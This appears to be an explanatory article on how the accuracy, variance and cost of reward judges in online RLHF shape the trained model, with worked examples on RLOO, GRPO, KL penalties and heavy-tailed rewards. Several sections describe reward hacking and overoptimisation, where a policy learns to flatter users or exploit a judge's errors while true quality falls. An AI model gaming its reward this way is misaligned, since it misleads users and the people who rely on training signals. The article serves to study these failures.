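# How the quality and cost of the reward signal in online RLHF affect the alignment of the trained model

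## How online RLHF produces and uses its reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its answers. Pretraining on web text produces a model that continues documents, so developers first fine-tune it on example conversations and then use RLHF to move it towards answers that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic recipe into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now also use the same training loop with scores from other language models and from programs that check answers.

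The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and whatever scores its answers is called the *judge*. Training moves the policy towards answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. This takes many scores, and some kinds cost developers thousands of times more than others. Whether the more expensive scores produce a better model depends first on how a training step uses them.

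### One training step

The policy receives a prompt and writes several answers to it, say four. The judge scores answer A at 0.9, B and C at 0.6 each, and D at 0.1. The average is 0.55. Subtracting it leaves +0.35 for A, +0.05 for B and for C, and −0.45 for D. These numbers are the *advantages*: how much better or worse each answer did than the policy's average on this prompt. The training program then changes the policy's weights θ according to

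$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathrm{adv}_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the move. The update makes A much more likely, B and C slightly more likely, and D less likely. The loop then repeats with other prompts and the slightly changed policy.

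Without subtracting the average, the update would raise the probability of every sampled answer, including D, because all four raw scores are positive. It would raise the better answers more, but separating them from the rest would take many samples. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value.

The group average depends partly on the answer being judged, because it includes that answer's own score. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this by comparing each answer with the average of the others. For A, that gives 0.9 − 0.433 = 0.467. For K answers, the result equals the difference from the group average times K/(K−1), so with four answers RLOO multiplies every advantage by 4/3. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for RLOO as a less resource-intensive substitute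 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, which trains an extra network to predict the baseline and can need four models in memory at once.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also subtracts the group average, but then divides by the group's standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation is 0.287, so the advantages become 1.22, 0.17, 0.17 and −1.57. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the size of the group, the diversity of the rewards, and the convention used for the standard deviation. The figures above use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, A's advantage is 1.06.

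None of these methods uses the absolute level of the scores. Adding 5 to all four leaves every advantage unchanged, so a judge that is equally generous to every answer does no harm. But if the judge gives all four the same score, the policy learns nothing about that prompt, however fair the score. An error in one score also changes the advantages of the other answers. Suppose D flatters the user and the judge therefore scores it 1.0 instead of 0.1. The group average rises to 0.775, which gives B and C advantages of −0.175. Training then makes B and C less likely, even though the judge scored them correctly.

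Left alone, the loop can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, and Ahmadian and colleagues note that training on a reward model without any brake makes the text less coherent. The usual brake is the *KL penalty*, which RLOO subtracts from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to give answer A, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers A's score from 0.9 to 0.7. GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the score, and *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. Lambert reports that many adaptations of this code for training reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

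### What makes the training online

Training is online when the answers come from the current policy. Offline methods instead use a fixed set of preferences collected beforehand. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers already labelled better and worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model. DPO needs no sampling or judge during training, so its labelling cost is known in advance, whereas an online run needs a new judgment for every answer the policy writes.

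The extra judgments let the policy train on its own current answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes part of RLHF's advantage over pure imitation to this, because the policy can find answers better than any in the demonstrations. *DeepSeekMath* directly compares two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks. One version trained on correct answers sampled from the starting model, the other on correct answers sampled from the current policy. They performed similarly early in training, when the two sources of answers were nearly the same, but the online version performed clearly better later.

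That drift makes scoring harder, since a reward model trained on earlier answers has to score new ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses "online" more strictly, for training that also collects new preference labels as the policy changes. A run can sample online while its reward model stays frozen. *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, with 10% of older data mixed in.

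### Four kinds of judge and their costs

Using a judge takes money or time because it requires labelling before training starts and computation for each score, and because the training hardware sits idle while it waits for scores.

People are the original judges and cost the most per judgment. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that one human comparison costs about 67 cents, based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words. This estimate excludes annotator training and the higher price of experts. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) observes that collecting new human labels is also too slow to keep a reward model up to date with the policy. People therefore usually label data in advance, and something faster does the scoring.

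A *reward model* is a language model with a small added output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, typically for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Scoring an answer then takes one run through the network, with no text generation. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimated that the computation costs roughly a hundredth of a cent per example on rented A100 processors.

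An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads judging instructions together with the answers and writes a verdict, often after a stretch of reasoning. A capable general model can do this without preference labels collected to train it as a judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated 6 cents per label at GPT-4's 2023 prices. Token prices have dropped since, but a judge that reasons at length writes many more tokens and takes longer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,985 comparisons took 107 seconds with a reward model alone and 1,113 seconds when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair.

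A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects an answer. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer gets a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the reference solution and 0 otherwise. Comparing two final answers in mathematics takes almost no computation, but writing the reference answers or tests is expensive, and many tasks can't be checked this way. GRPO computes advantages from these rewards in the same way as before. If one answer in a group of four passes, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero.

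Xu and colleagues trained on about 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Comparing every pair of answers would take six comparisons per prompt, or about 120,000 in total. At the estimates above, these would cost about 80,000 dollars with human labelers, about 7,000 with an LLM judge, and about 16 with a reward model, not counting the labels used to train it. Larger groups of answers require more judgments. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which would take 64 judgments per question if the judge scored each answer singly and 2,016 if it compared every pair.

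### From preferences to scores, and back

Most preference data consist of choices between two answers, because numerical ratings take more labour and need precise rubrics. To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

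The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂. Equal scores give 50%. The gap of 0.3 between A and B gives 57%, the gap of 0.8 between A and D gives 69%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Training a reward model means adjusting *r* to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, so Chen and colleagues conclude that preferences determine the reward only up to a shift, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model that scores all answers to one prompt around 5 and all answers to another around −2 can fit the data just as well as one without those shifts. The shifts are harmless in RLOO and GRPO because subtracting the group average removes them.

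It also follows that a judge need not produce scores at all. Xu and colleagues rewrite the RLOO advantage as an average of differences:

$$\mathrm{adv}_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)$$

For A this is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8)/3 = 0.467, the same as before. A pairwise reward model, which reads two answers and estimates the gap between them, can therefore be used directly in the training step. Xu and colleagues run each pair in both orders and combine the results, since such models can be biased by the order of the answers. An LLM judge that only picks the better answer can also be used if a win is given a numerical value. Xu and colleagues use the gap that Bradley-Terry would assign to a near-certain preference, and zero for a tie.

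This conversion discards the margins. If a win counts as 95% certainty, the gap is 2.94, and the four answers receive +2.94, 0, 0 and −2.94. B and C end up halfway between A and D, though their scores were much closer to A's.

### What "quality" covers

People often compare judges by *ranking accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that a judge puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this accuracy relative to a particular source of pairs. The source matters because benchmarks use ready-made pairs (*off-policy* answers), whereas in training the judge scores only what the current policy writes (*on-policy* answers). If the two differ a lot, the benchmark figure can be misleading about the judge's accuracy in training.

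Accuracy also measures how often a judge is wrong, but not whether its errors favour one kind of answer. Two judges can each be right on 80% of pairs, with one making its mistakes at random and the other making all of its mistakes in favour of flattering answers. Random mistakes push the policy in different directions on different prompts and tend to cancel, but the second judge's mistakes consistently push it towards flattery. Real reward models show signs of this kind of consistent bias. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can tell good content from attractive style, Xu and colleagues cite 46.6% accuracy for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then among the best of its kind. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the errors probably lean towards style.

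A pass/fail judge can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad answer that earns the reward, and a *false negative* is a good answer that does not. The *Youden index*, J, is the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. It is more informative than accuracy when good answers are scarce. If one answer in ten is correct, a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0 and it provides no training signal because it gives every answer in the group the same score.

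A low spread of scores also slows learning, even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of a judge's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. If a judge scored the four answers 0.59, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.51, its ranking and accuracy would be the same as the original judge's, but the variance would be a hundredth of what it was and the RLOO advantages a tenth. Reward variance depends on both the judge and the policy, as the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's.

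GRPO hides such shrinkage within a group because it divides by the standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.561, 0.560, 0.560 and 0.559 become advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the 0.001 differences between scores are noise, the policy still takes a full-sized step based on them.

### The outcome, and why the training reward cannot measure it

Developers ultimately want a good model, so the *outcome* has to be measured outside the training loop. It includes the trained model's score from people or from a *gold judge*, a stronger judge that did not supply the training reward. It also includes behaviour, such as whether the model admits what it does not know or agrees with users who are wrong. Xu and colleagues measured their models on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, three benchmarks in which a strong language model grades answers to open-ended requests. Such a grader can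 miss the same flaws as the training judge, and a model can get a high overall grade even if it flatters users more, so behaviour needs separate tests.

Every run also logs its average training reward, which takes no extra work. This average cannot replace a measure of the trained model's alignment, because training selects answers that the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates.

A toy example shows how far the two can diverge. A policy can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, each with a starting probability of one quarter, and the original scores are the true ones. Chen and colleagues give the exact optimum of KL-penalised training, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. We can train this policy once with the accurate judge and once with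 the judge that gives the flattering answer, D, a score of 1.0.

| Judge | KL strength β | Training reward, start → end | True score, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.1 | 0.55 → 0.87 | 0.55 → 0.87 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.55 → 0.63 |
| Overrates D | 0.1 | 0.78 → 0.96 | 0.55 → 0.32 |
| Overrates D | 1 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.55 → 0.53 |

The run with the highest final training reward, 0.96, is the worst of the four because its policy now gives answer D 71% of the time. This is usually called *reward hacking*, where the training reward rises while what it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. A stronger KL penalty limits the damage from the flawed judge, but it also prevents most of the gain from the accurate one.

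Unlike the toy case, real training has no true scores to consult. Razin and colleagues formalize RLHF as starting from a ground-truth reward that nobody can access directly, with the judge as a proxy for it. Experimenters get around this by choosing a gold judge and treating its scores as true, so their results are only as trustworthy as that judge.

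## Theory: what errors and flat scores do to learning

Random errors by the judge, and scores that barely differ between answers, mostly slow the policy's learning. Errors that favour a particular kind of answer can leave the trained model worse than the starting one, even when the judge ranks 96% of pairs correctly.

### Random errors

Take a pass/fail judge whose mistakes depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. It passes a good answer with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a bad answer with probability FPR (the false positive rate). Let q be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The expected reward is TPR when q = 1 and FPR when q = 0, and one line covers both cases:

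$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid q] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,q = \mathrm{FPR} + J q$$

J is the Youden index. If a share q̄ of the group is good, the group's expected average reward is FPR + J q̄. Subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(q_i - \bar q)$$

The false positive rate cancels because it raises every answer's expected reward equally, leaving J times the advantage that an error-free judge would give. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that this scaling is exact when the advantage is simply the reward minus the average.

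If the judge is right about 75% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, J = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. More generally, a judge with the same accuracy a on good and bad answers has J = 2a − 1, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and 55% gives 0.1. In a group of four with one good answer, an error-free judge produces advantages of 0.75 for the good answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The 75% judge produces 0.375 and −0.125 on average.

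The update from a single group can differ from the average update. In 14% of such groups, the 75% judge fails the good answer and passes at least one bad one, so the update pushes the good answer down. In another 12%, it gives all four answers the same score and the policy learns nothing. These effects cancel over many groups, but they add noise to a signal that is already half as strong. Raising the learning rate restores the average step size but also amplifies the noise.

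Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole GRPO run. They sort the policy's answers to a prompt into recurring types of solution, and track p, the total probability of the bad types. With one good type and one bad type, small steps and exact averages, the equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J fixes the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, however long the run. If J is below zero, bad answers take over. Most experiments with injected errors bear out the change of direction at zero, though some policies have collapsed while J was still positive.

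The factor p²(1−p)² also means that there is almost no learning when p is close to 0 or 1. If a policy never produces a good answer to a prompt, there is no good answer to reinforce, even with a perfect judge.

In GRPO, the signal doesn't scale with J alone, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which errors also change. The gap between the average advantage of a good answer and that of a bad one becomes J/σ. Suppose one answer in ten is good. An error-free judge passes 10% of answers, so σ is 0.30 and the gap is 3.33. The 75% judge passes 30%, so σ is 0.46 and the gap is 1.09. Its signal is therefore about a third of the error-free judge's, although its J is half as large. The table gives this ratio for three judges with the same J, assuming large groups.

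| Judge (J = 0.5 for all) | 10% of answers good | 50% good | 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 75% of good answers, 25% of bad | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Passes 50% of good answers, no bad ones | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Passes all good answers, 50% of bad | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Rad and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a judge with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps. By their equation, this holds for symmetric errors on prompts the policy gets right half the time, but is too optimistic for hard prompts. The table also shows that false positives do more harm than false negatives when good answers are rare, because wrongly passed answers then outnumber the good ones. Once the policy is mostly right, false negatives do more harm. Late in training, the remaining share of bad answers falls in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives and to 1/t² if there are none.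 Cutting that share to a quarter therefore takes four times as much training with false negatives and twice as much without them.

Once a KL penalty is added, the noisy judge and the perfect one no longer lead to the same result. The optimum of KL-penalised training depends on the reward only through r/β, so halving the signal has the same effect as doubling β. If the policy starts with 30% good answers and β is 0.5, an error-free judge takes it to 76% and the 75% judge to 54%. A smaller β would close this gap, but longer training would not. In Rad and colleagues' version of the equation with a KL penalty, the share of bad answers settles below its starting value for positive J and at the starting value for J = 0. For negative J, where the judge is misleading, the share settles above its starting value, but the penalty prevents a total collapse.

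J can also change during a run, since it depends on which answers the judge scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. For J to be positive, the verifier would have to pass more than 32% of the weak model's good answers, but more than 83% of the stronger model's. A J measured on the starting policy may therefore be out of date by the end of training.

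### Flat scores

Random errors increase the variance of the rewards. When one answer in ten is good, a judge that is right 75% of the time has a reward variance of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for an error-free judge, and the extra variance carries no information. A judge can also have the opposite problem, where it ranks the answers perfectly but gives them all nearly the same reward.

The reason this slows learning is easiest to see in a *tabular* policy, a simplified model in which every possible answer has its own adjustable number θ. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Raising the expected reward means moving each θ in proportion to

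$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. An answer contributes a large term only if it is both likely and scored well away from the average. If the likely answers all have scores near r̄, and the answers with distinctive scores are very unlikely, every term is small. The length of the whole gradient cannot exceed the standard deviation of the rewards.

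Razin and colleagues formalize this in three theorems about how long the expected true reward takes to rise by a chosen amount γ. All three assume rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, and a very small learning rate.

Their first theorem applies to ordinary language models, which generate one token at a time. It gives a minimum time that grows as

$$\Omega\big(\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}\big)$$

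where Var is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The Ω notation hides factors that depend on γ, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and the network. If these stay fixed, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The proof has to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly, and does so by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. The result holds for any reward one cares to measure, including the true one. But it is only a lower limit on the time, so a high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

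The second theorem compares two reward models on one prompt, for a tabular policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by γ, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises by γ quickly. The accurate model ranks the answers correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly the same score. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest, which it may rank wrongly. With this model, the time needed is at most proportional to one over the good answer's starting probability. Both models are constructed extremes, and Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy does not in itself make a reward model bad for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models raise the true reward quickly and others slowly.

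How much ranking accuracy matters also depends on the method. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The third theorem, also for tabular policies, shows that a ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can't be right for every policy. The construction uses two reward models and two families of starting policies with the same initial true reward. Each reward model scores a different good answer highest, and each family sometimes produces one of those answers but almost never the other. As a result, each reward model trains a different family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

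Razin and colleagues then tested whether variance matters in real training. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold judge and relabelled preference data with it. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the starting policy, and trained five reward models on different data. The share of on-policy pairs (pairs of answers sampled from the starting policy) was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward function kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores, which made it perfectly accurate but flat. They also trained the policy on ArmoRM directly, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

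| Reward function | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training used RLOO, with three runs of six epochs for each reward function. The flat reward function raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward more than training with ArmoRM, which defined the true reward. After one epoch, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. A measure that averaged variance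 with accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The reported rank correlations are consistent with a sample of only six reward functions, with ArmoRM left out. The usual formula gives a correlation of −0.28 from six points a 95% interval of about −0.89 to 0.69, so it does not show that accuracy hurts. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together almost perfectly (correlation above 0.99), so it is unclear from those five which of the two helped. The evidence that separates them comes mainly from the flat reward function, which the experimenters built for that purpose. It confirms that flatness can cancel the benefit of perfect ranking, but provides little evidence of how often real reward models are that flat.

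A second experiment used four public reward models on several policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The best reward model differed between policies, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in training reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did with ArmoRM, and could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy. The advantage of a high-variance, less accurate judge is therefore limited to short runs, which are common in practice partly because developers want to stop before reward hacking begins.

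Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that scaling up the scores did not change the pattern, even though multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold. When scores are flat, noise can dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and scaling enlarges the noise along with the gradient. Sampling more answers per prompt would reduce the noise. Training the reward model to leave a larger margin between better and worse answers might also help, but they leave that question open.

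### Errors the policy can exploit

Flat scores and random errors give the policy too little signal to learn from, whereas a judge that consistently overrates some kind of answer gives it plenty of signal to produce more of those answers. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if it depends on a feature of the answer that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce.

A small calculation shows why ranking accuracy can miss such an error. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, one neutral, one good and one bad, with these starting probabilities and values:

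| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.01 | −1 | 3 |

The judge scores the first two answers exactly right and the third badly wrong. Among pairs of answers sampled from the starting policy that differ in true value, it ranks 96% correctly. Someone who checked 100 random pairs would see the bad answer in about two of them.

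The next table applies the formula from the earlier toy example, starting probability times exp(r/β), to weaker and weaker KL penalties:

| KL strength β | Probability of neutral, good, bad | Judged value | True value | True value with an accurate judge | Judge's accuracy on the new policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 87% |
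| 1 | 0.32, 0.57, 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.08, 0.38, 0.54 | 1.99 | −0.15 | 0.83 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 2.97 | −0.97 | 0.97 | 0% |

As β decreases, the true value rises from 0.38 to a peak of 0.48 near β = 1.3, then falls to −0.15 at β = 0.5, while the judged value keeps rising. Following the judge improves the policy up to a point and then makes it worse, a pattern researchers call *reward overoptimisation*. The judge is the same in every row, but its accuracy drops from 96% to 11% because the policy has moved towards the answers the judge gets wrong.

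Differentiating the formula for the optimum shows where the turn comes. If V is the true value of an answer, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(V, r)$$

with the covariance taken over answers from the policy at that β. The true value improves as long as better answers tend to get higher scores among the answers the policy now gives. In the example, the covariance is 0.20 at the start, zero near β = 1.3, and −0.92 at β = 0.5. For a pass/fail judge with random errors, the covariance is J times the variance of true quality, so its sign never changes unless J does. For a flat judge it is small, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

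The size of the error matters as well as its direction. Suppose the judge scored the bad answer 1 instead of 3, tying it with the good one. The judge's accuracy would still be 96% if we count the tie as a mistake. But at β = 0.5 the true value would be 0.79 instead of −0.15, because training would no longer favour the bad answer over the good one.

The calculation describes the end of training, but a real run first has to sample the bad answer. With groups of four, about 4% of groups contain it. Suppose one of these groups also has two neutral answers and a good one. The neutral answers score 0, the good answer scores 1 and the bad answer scores 3, so the average is 1 and the advantages are −1, −1, 0 and +2. The update strongly reinforces the bad answer and does not reinforce the good one. Each such group makes the bad answer more common in later groups, so a run can appear to go well for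 some time before the model gets worse. A short run may end before that happens.

An LLM judge that samples its verdict can give the same answer a different score each time, and some of its errors average out over repeated scores. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so collecting more scores for that answer doesn't remove the error. Even so, fixed errors need not make the true value fall. Suppose the score is V + X, where the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any rise in the score is a real improvement, whatever the weight β on the KL penalty, so the true value never falls as the score rises. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy (the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities), the true value rises by 71% of what it would with an error-free judge.

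### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The normal distribution in that example matters because it makes extreme errors very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when extreme errors are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They again write the reward as U = V + X and ask whether a KL penalty can keep the error X from dominating. The answer depends on whether the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

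Their central result is that if the starting policy's reward is heavy-tailed, some other policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction moves a small probability c/t onto answers with rewards above a high threshold t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and it costs a KL divergence of roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

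Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy gives extreme answers 1% of the time and the KL divergence is about 0.16. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 answers and the KL divergence is about 0.0003, but the gain is still at least 10. If instead P(U > t) = exp(−t), the KL divergence is about 10 at both thresholds, so making extreme answers rarer no longer reduces it.

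The argument also applies to language models, since the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value V is light-tailed but errors make the judged reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose judged reward grows without limit while their true value stays no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the KL optimum also fails in this case because it divides by the average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at every β, so there is no best policy at any penalty strength.

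When a quantity is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. If the true value V and the error X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises V without limit. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and true value are independent in practice, and weaker conditions that look sufficient often aren't.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which an answer's true value, V, follows a standard normal distribution and the judge makes errors only when V is between −1 and 1. Those errors average zero at every value of V and have a variance of 4. If only answers scoring above a threshold are kept, then as the threshold rises, nearly all that remain are middling answers with large errors in their favour. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average true value at zero, while a direct calculation gives 1,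 the top of the range where the errors occur. Either way, the true value stops improving while the score keeps rising. If the errors were normal and independent of V, the true value would keep rising too.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards have heavy tails, using two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. On random tokens, its tail was harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

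If these measurements are typical, heavy tails do not explain why the true reward falls in experiments on overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is dependence between error and true value, as when the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer worse. The three-answer example has this dependence, since its one large error is in the reward for the worst answer, and it has no heavy tail because its rewards are bounded.

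The existence of a bad policy also doesn't mean that training will find it. The low-KL policies in the proof are one family among many that score highly, and the training dynamics determine which one a run reaches. Kwa and colleagues consider the bad outcome more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. With the KL divergence fixed, a policy can raise its score by making rare errors more extreme in exchange for lower quality elsewhere. They offer this as a toy argument rather than a theorem.

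In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post about this work, readers questioned whether error and true value are independent. One expected the two to be about equally heavy-tailed, and concluded that without independence almost any outcome is possible. According to another comment, the result then depends mostly on how good the most overrated outcomes are, which is reason enough not to train on a fixed heavy-tailed reward. The first objection is stronger for goals such as trading profit, where real gains can be enormous, than for chat answers, whose true quality probably doesn't vary by factors of a million.

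Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tail problem. Pass/fail verdicts and pairwise verdicts converted to a fixed gap are already bounded. Clipping the reward has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses if its rewards were clipped.

A different penalty can also help. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a rare answer much more likely. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average squared ratio of new to starting probabilities, with the average taken over the starting policy. They prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits how much judged reward can rise, including for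 some heavy tails, though not for power laws like the 1/t³ example. They had to create heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments, because common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

The new penalty changes how strongly the policy responds to an extreme score. Under the order-2 penalty, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero probability. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0 gives the good answer 93% and the bad one 7%, for a true value of 0.86. The highest true value possible with the KL penalty in that example is 0.48. But loosening the budget raises the threshold, and once the threshold reaches 1, only the bad answer is left. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee limits how far the judged reward can rise, but the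 true value can still fall to −1.

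## Experiments that inject errors of a known kind

In ordinary training nobody knows which of the judge's scores are wrong, so experimenters measure the effect of errors by introducing their own. They choose a task that a program can check, such as arithmetic or short coding problems, and change some of the checker's verdicts by a fixed rule. They train a policy on the altered verdicts, grade it with the original checker, and compare it with a control policy trained without the errors.

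This design gives exact error rates and a reliable measure of the outcome, but it limits most of the evidence to mathematics and code, where answers can be checked as right or wrong. Open-ended answers have no equivalent check, so the closest alternative is to swap the labels in preference data.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction about the Youden index, J, by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems. They used GRPO and made two passes over the data. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. They summarise their theory as saying that errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

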